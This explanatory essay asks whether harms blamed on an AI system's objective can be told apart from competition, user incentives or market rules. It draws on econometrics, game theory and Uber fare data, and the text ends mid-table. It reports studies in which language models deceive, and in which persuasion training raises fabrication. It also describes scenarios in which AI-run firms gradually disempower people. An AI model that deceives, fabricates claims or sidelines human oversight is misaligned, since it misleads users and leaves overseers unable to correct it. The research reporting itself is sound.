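# Observational equivalence of AI objectives in market and social outcomes

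## What does it mean for two AI objectives to be observationally equivalent?

Two AI objectives are observationally equivalent when they would produce the same data, however much of it an observer collected. The idea comes from econometrics, which fits economic models to data. Companies use AI systems to set prices, rank posts and screen job applicants. If prices rise or a feed fills with outrage, the cause could be a system built to maximise the wrong thing, but it could also be pressure from rivals, users' tastes or the rules of the market. People often blame the system's objective, so it matters whether an observer could use the data to distinguish between these explanations.

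Here, an objective is what a system's choices actually aim at, which may differ from what the designer specified or the company announces. An objective is misaligned with someone when it differs from what they want, and designers, users and the public can want different things. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the intended objective, which it calls the "true objective", and the proxy used for learning. In one of its examples, a model asked to optimise code writes a program that passes every supplied test but has a bug on some untested input. Someone who sees only the results of those tests cannot tell whether the model's objective was to write correct code or to pass the tests.

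Nobody observes an objective directly. An analyst can record only observables, such as prices, wages and the posts a feed shows. A structure is a full account of how these data arise, covering everyone's objectives, beliefs and constraints, and the rules by which they interact. Market and social data are harder to interpret because they often come from something close to an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing its behaviour, given what the others do. The analyst then sees firms and users only after they have adjusted to one another, and several different sets of motives could have led to the same outcome.

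### Pig iron and the prankster

In 1914 the economist Henry Moore published a statistical "law of demand" for pig iron in which price rose with quantity, although demand curves normally slope downward. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables*, a 2025 editorial, recounts Philip Wright's objection in a 1915 review of Moore's book. Moore treated rainfall as the driver of economic cycles. Wright pointed out that rainfall shifts the supply of crops but shifts the demand for pig iron, through its effect on business conditions. When demand shifts and supply doesn't, the points where the two curves cross trace out the supply curve, so Moore had probably mistaken a supply curve for a demand curve. Wright warned that if iron makers trusted the law and quadrupled their output in the hope of higher prices, they would find its prediction wrong.

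Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?*, call this review the first known publication in English to describe the identification problem in an empirical setting. Every recorded pair of price and quantity is an equilibrium, a point where the supply and demand curves cross. If both curves shift from month to month, these points scatter and follow neither curve. A line fitted through them may resemble demand or supply, depending on which of the two varies more, as Working (1927) argued in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*. Wright returned to the problem in 1928, in an appendix to a book on tariffs for animal and vegetable oils. He explained why prices and quantities alone generally reveal neither curve, and proposed a solution. Few people seem to have noticed. After the Second World War, part of his solution was independently rediscovered by the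 Cowles Commission, a group of economists and statisticians who formalized much of econometrics.

One of them, Tjalling Koopmans, gave the problem its classic exposition. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, first set aside every worry about small samples by assuming an unlimited supply of observations. Then came a prankster who knows the true curves and delights in fraud. To see the trick with numbers, let true demand and true supply be

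q + p = 10 + u (demand)

q − p = 2 + v (supply)

where q is quantity, p is price, and u and v are random shifts that nobody observes. The prankster adds two thirds of the first equation to one third of the second and announces the result as the demand curve. Two fifths of the first plus three fifths of the second becomes the supply curve:

q + p/3 = 22/3 + u′ (forged demand)

q − p/5 = 26/5 + v′ (forged supply)

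where u′ and v′ are the matching mixtures of u and v. The forged demand curve slopes down and the forged supply curve slopes up, as they should. Every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the forged pair. With no shifts, for example, both pairs give a price of 4 and a quantity of 6. Yet the forged demand curve is only a third as responsive to price as the real one, so anyone who used it to predict the effect of a tax would get the wrong answer. More data would not expose the fraud, because the forged curves fit all the data there could ever be.

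Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, turned this into a definition that applies well beyond markets. Each structure S generates one probability distribution H(y | S) for the observed variables y. Two structures S and S* are observationally equivalent if

H(y | S) = H(y | S*) for all y.

In their vocabulary, a model is the set of structures the investigator is willing to admit. A structure is identified within a model if no other structure in the model is equivalent to it. When only part of a structure matters, such as the slope of one curve or the objective of one firm, that part is identified if it has the same value in every admitted structure that fits the data equally well. Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the same definition of equivalence in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, where two hypotheses about a language model's alignment are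 equivalent under a test if they imply identical distributions for everything the evaluator can record.

Observationally equivalent structures can have different practical implications. Sargent (1975) used the term in the title of *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, which addressed a dispute partly about what monetary policy could achieve. In *What We Don't Know About the Monetary Transmission Mechanism*, Beyer and Farmer (2008) show that a model by Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer is equivalent to the standard new-Keynesian model as long as the data come from a single policy regime. The two models have different implications for how a central bank should design its policy, but data from that regime cannot show which model is right.

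### Four platforms, one feed

The same thing can happen with an AI system's objective, and a small example is enough to show it. A platform uses an AI system to choose the share s of sensational posts in its feed, a number between 0 and 1. Engagement (clicks, time spent) is highest at some share a and falls away on either side, as −(s − a)². User satisfaction, meaning how people rate the feed on reflection, peaks at a share b and follows −(s − b)². The system puts weight w on engagement and 1 − w on satisfaction, so it maximises

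−w(s − a)² − (1 − w)(s − b)².

At the maximum the derivative is zero:

−2w(s − a) − 2(1 − w)(s − b) = 0,

which gives

s = wa + (1 − w)b.

The platform settles on a weighted average of the two peaks. If an analyst finds s = 0.6 in the feed, at least four platforms would have produced that value.

| Platform | What it maximises | Why the share is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement platform | Engagement only (w = 1) | Engagement peaks at a = 0.6 |
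| Mixed platform | Half engagement, half satisfaction (w = 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Satisfaction platform | Satisfaction only (w = 0) | Satisfaction peaks at b = 0.6 |
| Constrained platform | An objective that peaks at 0.9 | Users want 0.6 and leave any platform that offers something else |

The first three differ only in the numbers that go into the formula. The constrained platform works differently. Left alone, its system would set the share of sensational posts in the feed at 0.9, but then all the users would leave. At 0.6, they have no reason to leave. Assuming that an empty platform scores worse on the system's objective than a busy one at 0.6, the system can't improve its score by changing the share, so 0.6 is an equilibrium.

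These differences are large. The engagement platform ignores its users' considered wishes entirely. If its users would on reflection prefer a share of 0.2, they are getting three times as much sensational material as they want. The satisfaction and constrained platforms both give people exactly what they want, although the constrained platform's objective is the most extreme of the four. An analyst who sees only the share of 0.6 cannot tell which platform produced it, even after another million days of the same result.

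### Equivalent relative to what?

It makes little sense to call two objectives equivalent without saying what data the analyst has. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of the many meanings economists have given the word "identification", bases its definition on what an analyst could learn from an unlimited amount of one particular kind of data. Suppose the analyst obtains surveys that measure satisfaction on exactly the scale of the formula. The satisfaction platform scores 0, the maximum, and the mixed platform scores −(0.6 − 0.4)², or −0.04. The surveys therefore distinguish these two platforms, which were equivalent to an analyst who saw only the feed. They don't distinguish the constrained platform from the satisfaction platform, however, because both score 0.

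The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* draws a related distinction between cases where current evidence is insufficient and cases where all possible evidence would be. Observational equivalence in the econometric sense falls between the two, because no amount of data of the specified kind can resolve it, but measuring something new may.

Observational equivalence also depends on which structures the analyst admits. Koopmans showed this by adding rainfall to the crop market, assuming that it affects supply but not demand. A mixture of the supply and demand equations can then no longer pass for the demand equation, because the mixture contains rainfall. It can still pass for the supply equation. Ruling out false demand equations this way requires both data on rainfall and the assumption that rain doesn't directly affect demand, which economists call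 an exclusion restriction. If rain also changes how much people want to buy, a mixture can again pass for the demand equation.

The feed works the same way. An analyst who takes for granted that a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, and who does not consider that users might leave, can solve for the weight:

w = (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5.

The answer is unique, but it is wrong if the feed in fact belongs to the constrained platform, and the analyst can't detect the error from the feed. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001) make the general point in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* that a correctly identified model need not correspond to the underlying structure. A unique answer shows only that exactly one of the candidates on the analyst's list fits the feed.

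Koopmans and Reiersol warned against the temptation to shorten the list until one candidate remains. They argued that scientific honesty requires a model to rest on prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps on simplicity, but never on the researcher's wish for an identified answer. Thirty years later, Sims (1980) used the heading "incredible identification" for his discussion of the restrictions that economists imposed on their models in advance. When somebody infers an AI system's objective from its results, the same suspicion is warranted about which other objectives and constraints they considered.

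Observational equivalence should cover an AI's beliefs as well as its objective. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise an average outcome Y, in a setting where blood pressure also plays a part. They give two internal models of the world that the AI could have, both of which imply exactly the same frequencies of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment. The models differ for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Under one model, the expected outcome is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0. Under the other, it is 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The AI's choice therefore reverses although its objective stays the same, so an unwelcome decision may come from a mistaken belief even when the objective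 is good.

Failure to identify something is often a matter of degree. With partial identification, unlimited data would narrow the unknown to a set of values but not to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, among platforms that follow the formula, a feed with s = 0.6 rules out every combination of w, a and b for which wa + (1 − w)b is not 0.6, including a pure engagement maximiser with a = 0.9. But the feed alone doesn't restrict w, because if both peaks are at 0.6, any weight from 0 to 1 produces the same feed. Bounding w would require further information about the peaks.

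### What the objective is, and what it caused

Suppose that a share of 0.6 does damage, say to public debate, and that 0.3 would be best for the public. People who blame the AI's objective are usually claiming both that the objective is bad and that it caused the damage. The objective caused the damage if a different objective, with everything else unchanged, would have led to a different outcome.

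Both claims hold for the engagement platform. If its system had an objective that peaked at 0.3, the share would drop to 0.3. Only the first claim holds for the constrained platform. Its objective is worse than the engagement platform's because it peaks at 0.9, which is further from what the public needs. But even with an objective that peaked at 0.3, the system would still have to offer 0.6 or lose its users to a platform that did. Someone who proved conclusively that the objective peaks at 0.9 would have found a misaligned objective but would still be mistaken about what caused the harm. The satisfaction platform's objective did cause the harm, since the same change would lower the share, yet it is exactly the objective its users would choose for it.

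Researchers can also learn about causes without knowing anything about objectives. Lewbel gives the example of a treatment assigned by a coin flip. The difference in average outcomes between people who got the treatment and people who did not is the treatment's average effect, and no theory of why it works is necessary. A platform could flip a coin for each user to decide who gets the AI-ranked feed, then compare how angry the two groups are a month later, without knowing w, a or b. This would measure the effect of the whole system relative to whatever the other group saw. It would not isolate the effect of the system's objective, because a system with a different objective might have ended up at the same share. Lewbel also notes that such experiments routinely assume away social interactions and general equilibrium effects, meaning the ways in which one person's treatment alters other people's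 outcomes or the market as a whole. A trial on a few thousand users has little effect on rival platforms and advertisers, but giving everyone the same feed may affect them more.

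## What else could produce the outcomes blamed on misaligned AI?

Suppose that false and inflammatory posts spread through a social network where an AI system ranks the feed. The system may have the wrong objective. The company may be copying its rivals for fear of losing its audience. Users may be posting falsehoods for attention or money. Or the cause may be the design of the rules, interfaces and metrics that everyone works within. For example, the network might count an angry reply and a grateful one as equally good engagement. All four explanations fit the same feed, but they predict different results if someone changed one of these factors.

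| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The model's objective | A model with a different objective, in the same position, would produce a different feed | Retrain or replace the model |
| Competitive pressure | A company that changes its model alone loses users to rivals, and the posts keep spreading | Rules or agreements that bind every competitor |
| Users' incentives | The posts spread under any ranking system for as long as users gain from them | Change what users gain, or help them check claims |
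| Environment design | Very different models produce similar feeds under the same rules, and all the feeds change when the rules do | Rewrite the rules, the interface or the metric |

A regulator who blames the wrong cause can choose an ineffective or harmful remedy. If the regulator blamed the AI's objective and ordered the constrained platform described earlier to halve its share of sensational posts, users would move to a rival and see as much sensational material as before. If the regulator blamed competition for the engagement platform's behaviour and shielded it from rivals, the platform's AI would go on maximising engagement, and users would have no other platform to move to.

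*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco when three AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings because these secure more tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems treat the bookings as real demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has followed its specification exactly. Retraining one reservation system would mostly hurt its own users, whereas a deposit on every booking would make phantom bookings expensive for all three.

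These systems could still be called misaligned, depending on whose interests count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes misalignment caused by a badly specified objective from misalignment caused by poor information or by conflicts between the people a system affects. The booking systems serve their own users at the expense of restaurants and other diners, so specifying more accurately what those users want would not help.

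### Harm that no system aims at

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system pursues a bad goal. They argue that these institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't function without human labour. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Workers spend that income, which gives companies a reason to make what people want. Governments that rely on taxes from their citizens' work have a similar reason to keep them productive. Companies and governments will both have less reason to serve people in these ways if AI does most of the work.

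Competition drives much of this process. A company that insists on close human oversight makes decisions more slowly than competitors that don't, and loses business to them. Trouble in one area also spreads to others, since companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can lobby against rules that would protect workers. Meanwhile, each AI system may be following its own specification. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, mandating human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. But they expect the incentive to get around such limits to grow as the limits become more costly, and think the limits will achieve much less if only some countries adopt them.

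This forecast depends on how people respond along the way. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios feedback only ever makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against new technologies and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but argue that companies and states with a stake in AI would use their growing power to weaken it.

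*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a related story three times with different details. Companies start using AI software to manage their businesses, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs no human input. In all three versions, they eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. In the original story, the companies abandon banks for digital currencies. In another version, AI replaces engineers before it replaces managers, and in the other, banks automate to keep up with the companies.

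Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, because it continues no matter who carries out each step. Similarly, a group walking to a restaurant will get there even if one member wanders off for a while. Someone looking back on the disaster could blame the many AI systems, and conclude that each should have strongly preferred not to marginalise people. They could also blame the competitive pressure to produce, and conclude that companies needed less of it and more cooperative ways of dealing with each other. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary. The stories illustrate the idea but don't test it, because Critch chose the endings.

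### Why the objective may still matter

The production web story includes misaligned objectives, so it isn't a clean example of harm without them. The companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training tuned for productive business practices, and people eventually realise that these objectives conflict with human survival. A company whose AI had the same objectives as its shareholders could automate just as fast and reinvest just as much, but it would still use the proceeds for things its shareholders care about, including breathable air.

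Competition can explain why companies produce so much, but it can explain why people stop benefiting only if serving them is so expensive that any company that continues to do so fails. Much of the disagreement is about the size of that cost. Competition could also reduce alignment indirectly. A board might tell its AI to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down, and each such concession would leave the company a little less aligned with the people it is supposed to serve.

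Tests of current models suggest that deception depends on both the model and its circumstances. *DecepEval* (2026) measured deception by nine models in tasks that required software tools, under outside conditions such as incentives and pressure. Every condition increased deception in every model, and incentives had the largest effect in eight of the nine. But the rates varied considerably between models, and both DeepSeek models exceeded 70% under every condition. Since the models faced the same conditions, the differences between them must come from the models themselves, although the cause could be their abilities or habits from training rather than their objectives.

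Deceptive behaviour doesn't prove that a system has a deceptive objective. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deceit, but nothing in the system favours that result. Shkolnikov proposes checking whether a model prefers a falsehood only when the falsehood benefits it. Denying a trade it made protects the model's gains, but confessing to a trade it didn't make has no such benefit. A model that favours only the false denial is probably responding to the benefit of misleading people. Even then, the objective could have come from its training or its instructions.

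### Training a model to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, investigated whether competition could make models misaligned. They had two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful and had them write two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different backgrounds, who chose between the two versions. El and Zou trained the model on the version most of these people preferred, a method called rejection fine-tuning. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

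El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o look for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A 50% win rate means the simulated audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Harmful content before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
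| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

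Harmful content became more common in nine of these ten comparisons, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the paper's abstract. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Nobody bought anything in the simulation, and the 6.3% is the amount by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50%. The two numbers also come from different training runs, the gain from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. That rise amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and the rise comes entirely from one of those gradings. In the other two, it flagged 26 pitches both before and after training.

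The jump in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The results also varied with how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used demographic traits such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the persuasive gains carried over to humans in that task. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

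The experiment can't show that competition was necessary, because it had no comparison group that trained without a rival message. Nobody seems to have replicated it directly. The closest study is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), in which a model trained without a rival. The model played the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, a London court, and was rewarded for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. With a stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. A reward for persuasion is evidently enough to encourage fabrication, even without a competitor.

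The juror also affected the result. After training, the model fabricated something in 73% of games if it had trained against a neutral juror, and in nearly all games if the juror was stubborn. Some of this wasn't deliberate deception. When Wei and colleagues asked the models about their own fabrications, the models accepted some as true, and they got worse at recognising fabrications as training went on.

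In a market, the rival explanations may be stages of one causal process. Competition gives a company a reason to train its model on whatever wins, which depends on users and on whether the rules punish lying. Training then makes the model tend to behave that way. Because the market shaped the model, the behaviour can't be blamed on only one of them. But more lying doesn't always help a model compete. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), where AI agents bid against each other, strong models that don't reason at length before answering won 80% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, they deceived more and won only 66%.

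Even if the explanations are stages of one causal chain, it matters where someone intervenes, because a model can keep a behavior after the pressure that produced it has gone. Wei and colleagues tested their models on selling houses and giving nutrition advice, neither of which was part of the training, and found more fabrication there too. Weaker competition wouldn't remove this behavior from a model that already has it, but retraining might. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty when they combined guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for misaligned ones. But if that balance loses a company customers, the company has a reason to drop the penalties. A rule that applies to every company avoids this problem. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election content, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable restriction for sales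 or social media.

### Delegation games

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood use game theory to separate some of these causes. In a delegation game, each principal, such as a person or a company, hands its decisions to an AI agent, and the agents then interact. The agents have one set of payoffs and the principals have another.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the seafront, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the seafront. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and score 3 each. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4.

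Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, after rescaling both so that units don't matter. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite. A car that loves motorways is poorly aligned with a passenger who wants to see the sea.
- **Individual capability** is how well an agent does by its own standards, given what the others do. It is 1 if the agent picks its best available option and 0 if it picks its worst.
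- **Collective alignment** compares the agents' preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about everyone's combined payoff.
- **Collective capability** measures how well the agents work together. For fully capable agents, it is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium (an average of 3 for the cars) and the best possible outcome (4) that they manage to close. Two cars that agree to split up score 1.

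Any value of one measure is compatible with any values of the others, so a terrible outcome is possible even when every agent is perfectly capable and wants exactly what its principal wants. Suppose two sellers have such agents. If both agents write honest advertisements, each seller earns 99. If only one exaggerates, its seller earns 100 and the other earns 0. If both exaggerate, customers stop believing advertisements and each seller earns 1. Exaggerating always earns more, whatever the other agent does, so both agents exaggerate and each seller gets 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such a game can be arbitrarily close to the full range of possible payoffs. Aligning each agent more closely with its seller can't help, because the alignment is already perfect. The sellers need an enforceable agreement to be honest. The measures count only the principals' welfare,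 so they ignore customers who bought something because of a false advertisement.

To estimate the measures, Sourbut and colleagues assume that an observer sees the agents' choices and the resulting payoffs for both agents and principals. Alignment is then relatively easy to estimate, but capability is harder because it depends on what the agents could have achieved with choices they may never have made. To estimate capability, the observer also has to see the agents act both alone and together, and even then gets only upper bounds, assuming no payoff is negative. Someone who has only a record of prices or posts sees neither set of payoffs, and the agents' payoffs are the objectives they are trying to discover.

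## When does competition fix the outcome whatever the participants want?

Competition can keep an outcome the same even when the participants' objectives change. The constrained platform described earlier, for example, would lose its users if it changed its feed. Economists have studied more extreme cases, in which people choose at random and the total of their choices still looks as if they had chosen carefully. In such cases, researchers cannot learn anything about anyone's objective from data on the total, but they often can from other data on the same market.

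### Survivors without motives

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argues that an economist can predict which kinds of firm will survive without knowing what their owners want. Only firms that make profits stay in business, whether their owners were pursuing profit, copying a neighbour or guessing. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. If the gasoline is moved to another road, the traffic appears there instead, although no traveller has changed route. Someone who inferred the travellers' objectives from the traffic would wrongly conclude that they were all looking for gasoline.

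Long success doesn't rule out luck either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may have survived by chance, and nobody can judge how likely that is without knowing how many similar firms started out.

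In Alchian's argument, a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits, and it has to beat only its actual competitors. As Alchian points out, someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf. A company whose costs are far below its rivals' can therefore survive with an AI system whose objective is somewhat wasteful. Selection removes objectives that lead to losses, but it determines a single outcome only if every other outcome leads to losses.

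### Random shoppers

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about consumers. Economists usually assume that consumers choose the best combination of goods they can afford, and use this to explain why people buy less of a good when its price rises. Becker assumed instead that consumers choose at random among all the combinations that use up their income.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof that demand still slopes downward. A shopper with income I spends a random share α of it on good x, which has price p, and the rest on good y. The shopper buys

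x = αI / p,

so average purchases are

x̄ = ᾱI / p,

where ᾱ is the average share. In Becker's version, every point on the budget line is equally likely, so ᾱ is one half. With an income of $100 and a price of $5, shoppers buy 10 units on average. If the price doubles to $10, they buy 5. Nobody has decided to cut back, but the same money buys less.

The result holds even if shoppers are no poorer after the price rise. Suppose y costs $5 throughout, so that the average shopper starts with 10 units of each good. After the price of x doubles, this combination costs $150. If everyone's income rises to $150 so that they can still afford it, they spend an average of $75 on x, which buys 7.5 units at $10 each, still fewer than 10.

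Shoppers who carefully maximise utility can produce exactly the same average demand curve as shoppers who choose at random. With Cobb–Douglas preferences, a standard textbook form, they always do best by spending a fixed share of income on each good. If that share is half of a $100 income, each careful shopper buys 10 units at $5 and 5 units at $10, which matches the random shoppers' average. The two groups can be told apart only from individual receipts, because at $5 every careful shopper buys 10 units, while random shoppers buy anything from 0 to 20.

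Average demand still depends on what people like, since shoppers who spend 90% of their income on x buy 18 units at $5. The share also has to stay the same when the price changes. If shoppers spent 40% of their income on x at $5 and 90% at $10, perhaps because they took a high price as a sign of quality, they would buy 8 units at the lower price and 9 at the higher one.

Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, objected that Becker's argument still depended on rationality. Langlois (2009) explains in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that Becker assumed consumers take prices as given. The budget line shows what random shoppers would buy at each price, but not how that price comes about. If a shop has unsold goods, somebody has to notice and decide to cut the price. The 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960) reprints the whole exchange. Its editors,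 Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet, summarise Kirzner as replying that Becker had implicitly assumed there were people who pursue objectives.

### Random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, went further than Becker by letting random traders set the prices too. They used a double auction, where buyers can bid and sellers can post asking prices at any time, and they trade when a bid and an ask meet. Every buyer had a private value for the good and every seller had a private cost. Each market had 12 traders, and the experiment compared business students with computer programs (reviewed in Ladley, 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*). The programs named random prices, without any strategy or learning.

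In one version, the programs could name any price in the permitted range. In the other, buyers could not bid above their value and sellers could not ask for less than their cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. With the restriction, efficiency was close to 100%.

The restriction helps by preventing trades that lose money. Without it, a buyer who values the good at $4 might pay $7 to a seller whose cost is $9. The buyer would lose $3 and the seller $2, for a combined loss of $5. Under the restriction, buyers with high values can also bid more than buyers with low values, so they usually trade first, and sellers with low costs have the same advantage.

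Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes mostly from the rules of the auction, not from the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2021). Gode and Sunder called their restriction on traders a budget constraint, but a real buyer can bring more money to a market than the good is worth to them. To stop such a buyer from overpaying, the organisers would have to find out the good's value to the buyer and confiscate any cash above that amount. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the restriction really describes the traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly concludes that Gode and Sunder's trading programs are more rational than people had believed.

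This objection seems right, and it narrows the result considerably. The auction makes up for a lack of skill among traders who avoid losses, but not for every possible objective. An AI trader willing to lose money to hurt a rival would not have to obey the restriction, and the market could be much less efficient.

Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices in these simulations do not converge, contrary to what Gode and Sunder had reported. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the restricted random programs, 1.70 for human traders after the first few periods, and 1.74 for programs that learned in a simple way from earlier bids and trades. Gjerstad and Shachat compare the random programs to a grain exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 ten minutes later, and the same thing happens day after day.

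So an observer can't tell the restricted programs from skilled traders by the total gains from trade, but can easily do so from a list of prices. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accepts that some market outcomes are sensitive to traders' intelligence and others are not.

### What happened when Uber raised its fares

Ride-hailing is a real example, because the company sets the fare but drivers decide how much to work. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) studied UberX, Uber's standard service, in 36 US cities over 138 weeks from June 2014. Uber changed the base fare several times in every city. The researchers tracked the price of a typical trip of 6 miles and 16 minutes and estimated what happened after each change, controlling for lasting differences between cities, events that affected all cities in the same week, and a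 separate trend in each city.

In the first week after a 10% fare increase, drivers earned about 6% more per hour. The higher earnings led more drivers to go out and each to work longer, while the higher fare put off some passengers. With more drivers competing for fewer trips, each driver spent more time waiting. Economists call this business stealing, because every extra hour one driver works takes some trips from the others. By the eighth week, the gain in hourly earnings had shrunk to about 1%.

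The table shows Hall and colleagues' long-run estimates.

| Outcome | Effect of a 10% higher base fare |
|---|---|
| Drivers' hourly earnings | +0.7%, with a confidence interval that includes zero |
| Utilisation (share of working time spent with passengers) | −7% |
| Passengers' waiting time | −6% |
| Total hours of passenger transport | −2.5% |
| Average surge multiplier | −2% |

The surge multiplier is the extra charge Uber applies when there are too few drivers. A driver's hourly earnings are roughly the base fare times the surge multiplier times utilisation, and these changes nearly cancel out:

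1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 ≈ 1.003.

Free entry explains why they should. Suppose drivers can earn w dollars an hour in other jobs, and anyone can start or stop driving at any time. Let p be the fare for an hour with a passenger and x be utilisation. Ignoring costs, drivers keep joining or leaving until

px = w.

If w is $20, drivers are busy for 40 minutes of every hour when the fare is $30 per busy hour, and for 20 minutes when it is $60. They earn $20 an hour in both cases. This example assumes an unlimited supply of drivers, which is the extreme case of free entry. In Hall and colleagues' model, drivers offer more hours when they earn more, so a higher fare can still leave them slightly better off.

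The study has unusually good data but also weaknesses. Hall and Knoepfle were employees and shareholders of Uber, and Horton's spouse had been both. Their contract meant that nobody, including Uber, reviewed the manuscript before its release. The main estimate also uses gross earnings, which are measured after Uber's fee but before drivers' spending on fuel and wear on their cars. A higher fare could reduce some of these costs, because drivers without passengers go more slowly or stop. When Hall and colleagues subtracted an estimated 30 cents per mile, the effect on earnings was still slightly positive but much less precise.

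### What the fare-setter leaves behind

Suppose an AI system sets fares for a ride-hailing service, and its objective might be either cheap rides or quick pickups. If drivers can enter the market freely, they earn about the same under both objectives, so their earnings can't show which one the system has. Waiting times, utilisation and the number of trips can help distinguish them. A system aiming for quick pickups sets a high fare, which leaves many drivers idle and close to the next passenger but also discourages some people from travelling. A system aiming for cheap rides sets a low fare, so more people travel and drivers are busier, but passengers wait longer.

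Hall and colleagues' model shows how much an analyst can learn from these other outcomes. Raising the fare always lowers utilisation, but its effects on passengers' trips and drivers' hours depend on the starting fare.

| Fare before the increase | Passenger transport | Drivers' working hours | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the level passengers prefer | Rises | Rises | Passengers and drivers |
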